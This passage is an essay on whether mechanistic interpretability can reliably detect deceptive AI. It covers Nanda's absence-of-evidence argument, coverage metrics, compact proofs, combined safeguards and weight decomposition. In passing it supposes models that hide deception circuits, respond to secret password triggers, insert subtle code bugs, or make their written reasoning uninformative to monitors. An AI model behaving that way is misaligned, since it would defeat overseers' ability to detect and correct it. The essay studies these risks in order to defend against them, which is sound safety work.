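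The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models perform a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. The variables for each task are therefore usually inactive, and a dictionary of limited size may learn them instead of every combination of their values. Sam Marks added some evidence that latents reflect more than patterns in the text. When he and his collaborators trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M with random weights, most latents showed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to single tokens. This shows that the model's training affects the latents, but not that the model computes with them.

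In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that listing every type of feature is "very poorly specified". The results on retraining and splitting support him, because the list of latents changes with the random seed and the dictionary's width.

### Why absence is hard to prove

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Finding a circuit for deception proves that the model has one, but finding none may only mean that researchers missed it. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

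The answer depends on where such a circuit is likely to be. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing one, and researchers always recognise it if it lies in the part they understand. The table shows the chance that the circuit exists if they look and find nothing.

| Share understood | If the circuit could be anywhere | If half of such circuits lie in whatever is left over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
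| 99% | 0.11% | 5.3% |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 5.3% |

The last column is an extreme case in which understanding more of the model doesn't help at all. Something like it could happen if dangerous circuits are unusually hard to explain, for example because they depend on rare features or the model has learned to hide them.

Nanda does not recommend abandoning interpretability for tests of a model's behaviour, because he thinks those tests have equally deep problems. He is pessimistic about what human researchers will achieve if they continue on their present path, but says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

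### Running only the explained part

One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model would not need to prove anything about the rest. They could run only the part they understood and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a circuit for deception. Ideally, the reduced model could still automate research, or serve as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the remainder.

This proposal requires the explained part of the model to be harmless and still useful, but the dangerous features don't have to be among those explained. If the tail hypothesis is right, leaving out the tail would remove much of the danger. For instance, a model without the rare feature that recognises a secret password could not respond to that password. But if the danger comes from unusual combinations of common features, it would remain in the reduced model, and researchers would still have to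 find it.

Leaving out features could also make a model less safe. A dictionary trained on web text may have no features for refusing requests, and a model that ran only on the dictionary's latents might lose its ability to refuse.

A critic who had debated Nanda before accepted the proposal in principle but doubted that anyone was close to 99.9%. As far as this critic knew, no explanation accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. These figures come from causal scrubbing, which measures how well a model performs when it can use only the correlations in its input that the explanation names. Researchers had used this method to test explanations of how models continue repeated sequences and how a small model checks whether brackets balance. A few months later, one of these researchers said they were confused about what the percentages meant.

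Low scores are a problem with present tools, and some scores have improved. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Rohin Shah wrote that circuits could not recover 99% of the loss, even for a single behaviour, while staying meaningfully sparse. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement score much better, but they leave attention unexplained. Explaining whole models is much further off, since replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction lowers performance as much as a tenfold cut in training compute.

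Another reply questioned whether high scores would show understanding at all, because a reconstruction may carry information that the explanation leaves out. An explanation might label a latent "Golden Gate Bridge", while the rest of the model receives the latent's exact strength, say 3.217, and could use the digits for something else. With 100 active latents and eight bits of precision each, the strengths could carry up to 800 bits per token that a list of the active latents omits. The reply granted that a stricter definition of understanding might fix this. For example, researchers could round each strength to the precision their explanation accounts for before running the model. The coverage score would probably fall, but it would be a better measure of understanding.

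The same reply argued that even a genuine understanding of 99.9% might involve a very long tail of heuristics, each of which makes sense alone, and that nobody knows what could emerge when they combine. This is closer to an objection in principle, because better measurement and more accurate explanations of each heuristic would not predict their combined effect. The writer also thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligent system could smuggle something harmful past people who thought they understood it. But the writer's main worry was tractability, and they thought the proposal could plausibly help if researchers solved that.

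### What the percentage measures

Understanding 99.9% of a model could refer to any of the three kinds of coverage. Some dictionaries already explain that much of the activation variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of it, but if one direction is excluded, a third of the remaining variance is unexplained.

Coverage of average behaviour is more relevant to whether a reduced model would be useful, but high coverage can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose that deleting a layer's activations raises the loss by 8 nats. A reconstruction that recovers 99.9% of this still raises the loss by 0.008 nats. Omitting 16,000 latents could account for that whole increase if each fires once in ten million tokens and its absence raises the loss on that token by 5 nats.

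The same score may also mean less in a larger model. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a great deal, while GPT-4 might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right with only 5% of its circuits. If so, a large model could do well on ordinary text after losing most of its internal structure.

Nanda's question is about how much high-stakes behaviour an explanation covers, which has no standard formula. The amount of explanation needed depends on the purpose. One participant in a related discussion guessed that an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network, if that part shows when the circuits for deception are active. Methods that keep working when training pushes against them might require explaining nearly 100%.

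### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof could replace the percentage with a guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how compact proofs do this. Researchers turn their explanation $E$ into a program $V$, called a verifier, which examines the model's weights $\theta$ and returns a lower bound on its accuracy:

$$V(\theta, E) \;\le\; \text{average accuracy of } M_\theta \text{ on inputs from } \mathcal{D}$$

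Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a stated distribution of inputs. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong. A poor explanation can only make the bound lower or the proof slower, so nobody has to trust the researchers' descriptions of individual features.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested the idea on small models that find the largest of $K$ numbers, using one layer with attention but no MLP. The obvious way to prove how well such a model performs is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers, that takes 16.8 million runs for sequences of four and about $10^{18}$ for sequences of ten.

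Understanding the model makes the proof shorter. In simplified form, the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Suppose that the attention score of the largest number, $m$, is higher than that of every smaller number by at least $\delta$. Its share of the attention is then at least

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

Suppose also that attending to $m$ favours the right answer over any wrong one by at least $g$, and that attending to another number favours a wrong answer by at most $h$. The right answer then wins by at least

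$$\alpha\, g - (1-\alpha)\,h$$

If this result is positive, the model is right on every sequence to which these limits apply. For $K = 4$ and $\delta = 3$, $\alpha$ is 0.87, so $g$ only needs to be more than 15% of $h$. With 64 numbers, a computer can find these limits in several hundred thousand comparisons, regardless of sequence length. Wherever the result is not positive, the proof has to count the model as wrong, so the guaranteed accuracy may be well below the true accuracy.

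Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is. But they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this work.

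The main obstacle is noise in the weights that no explanation accounts for. A proof must cover the worst case, in which these errors all add up instead of partly cancelling. If 10,000 equal errors have random signs, their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one error, but the worst case is 10,000 times. Errors also compound from step to step. If noise could increase a quantity by 10% at each of 20 steps, the worst case is a 6.7-fold increase. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". Large language models have many more layers than the test models, and their dictionaries leave an error at every layer, so bounds for them could easily be too weak to be useful.

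Even a tight bound would usually cover only average behaviour. The proof takes the worst case for the unexplained part of the weights, but it averages accuracy over inputs. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy allows a million failures in a billion queries. Ruling out a harmful act that happens once in 100 million queries would need a far tighter bound and a definition of harm that a computer can check.

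Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which could assume that most noise cancels. The research organisation ARC is pursuing estimates of this kind. The Matching Sampling Principle is central to its updated agenda. It says, roughly, that an estimate based on a model's structure should be at least as accurate as one made by sampling the model's outputs with the same amount of compute. But a heuristic estimate can be wrong, and the risk is greatest if a dangerous behaviour depends on structure that looks like noise.

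### Partial coverage as one safeguard

Nanda instead proposes using interpretability alongside other imperfect safeguards. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful. The interview's introduction suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill in the gaps. Wiblin raised the worry that deception could be in the 10%, or the 1%, that nobody understands.

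Combining safeguards helps most when they fail in different cases. Suppose three safeguards miss 20%, 20% and 50% of dangerous acts. If their failures are independent, 2% of the acts get past all three. If they tend to fail on the same acts, as many as 20% could. Interpretability may be valuable here because examining a model's internals could catch a model that has learned to say the right things. Reading a model's written reasoning is another possible safeguard, but Nanda called it very fragile because some kinds of training could make the reasoning uninformative.

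Some researchers hope that partial coverage will catch deception. They argue that a fifth of the circuits may account for most of a model's behavior, and that deception should involve some of those circuits because it needs large-scale coordination across the network. This is plausible for long, complicated schemes but less convincing for a subtle bug inserted into otherwise normal code, which may need little computation beyond what the model already uses for programming. *Some thoughts on mech interp* raises the broader concern that detecting lies might not be tractable and that interpretability may provide little protection against loss of control.

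Partial understanding can also be enough for a specific fix. Marks and colleagues removed most of a classifier's reliance on gender by judging 67 latents, without explaining the rest of the model. But one critic of Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive, or help much with safely using a model already known to be scheming.

### The case for aiming higher

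People who still want near-complete understanding worry that useful tools will replace it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a measured result, and be honest about which they are doing. It gives the example of tools that answer questions about activations in ordinary language. These tools may score well even when they describe reasoning that the activations do not contain.

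Splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations might also avoid some of the problems with dictionaries. *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025) discusses one method for doing this. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. If the pieces add up exactly, there is no reconstruction error, and researchers who leave out an unexplained piece know precisely which weights they have removed. They would still have to explain every piece they kept, and a piece that matters only on rare inputs would be as hard to test as a rare latent. The interview also covers the method's use on toy models and how much compute it needs, which will largely determine whether it can work on a large language model.

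The labour needed may matter less in future. Nanda, though pessimistic, thinks it reasonably likely that large numbers of AI systems will do interpretability research before superintelligence exists, and they could inspect every latent in detail. He would still prioritise using them for oversight and control.
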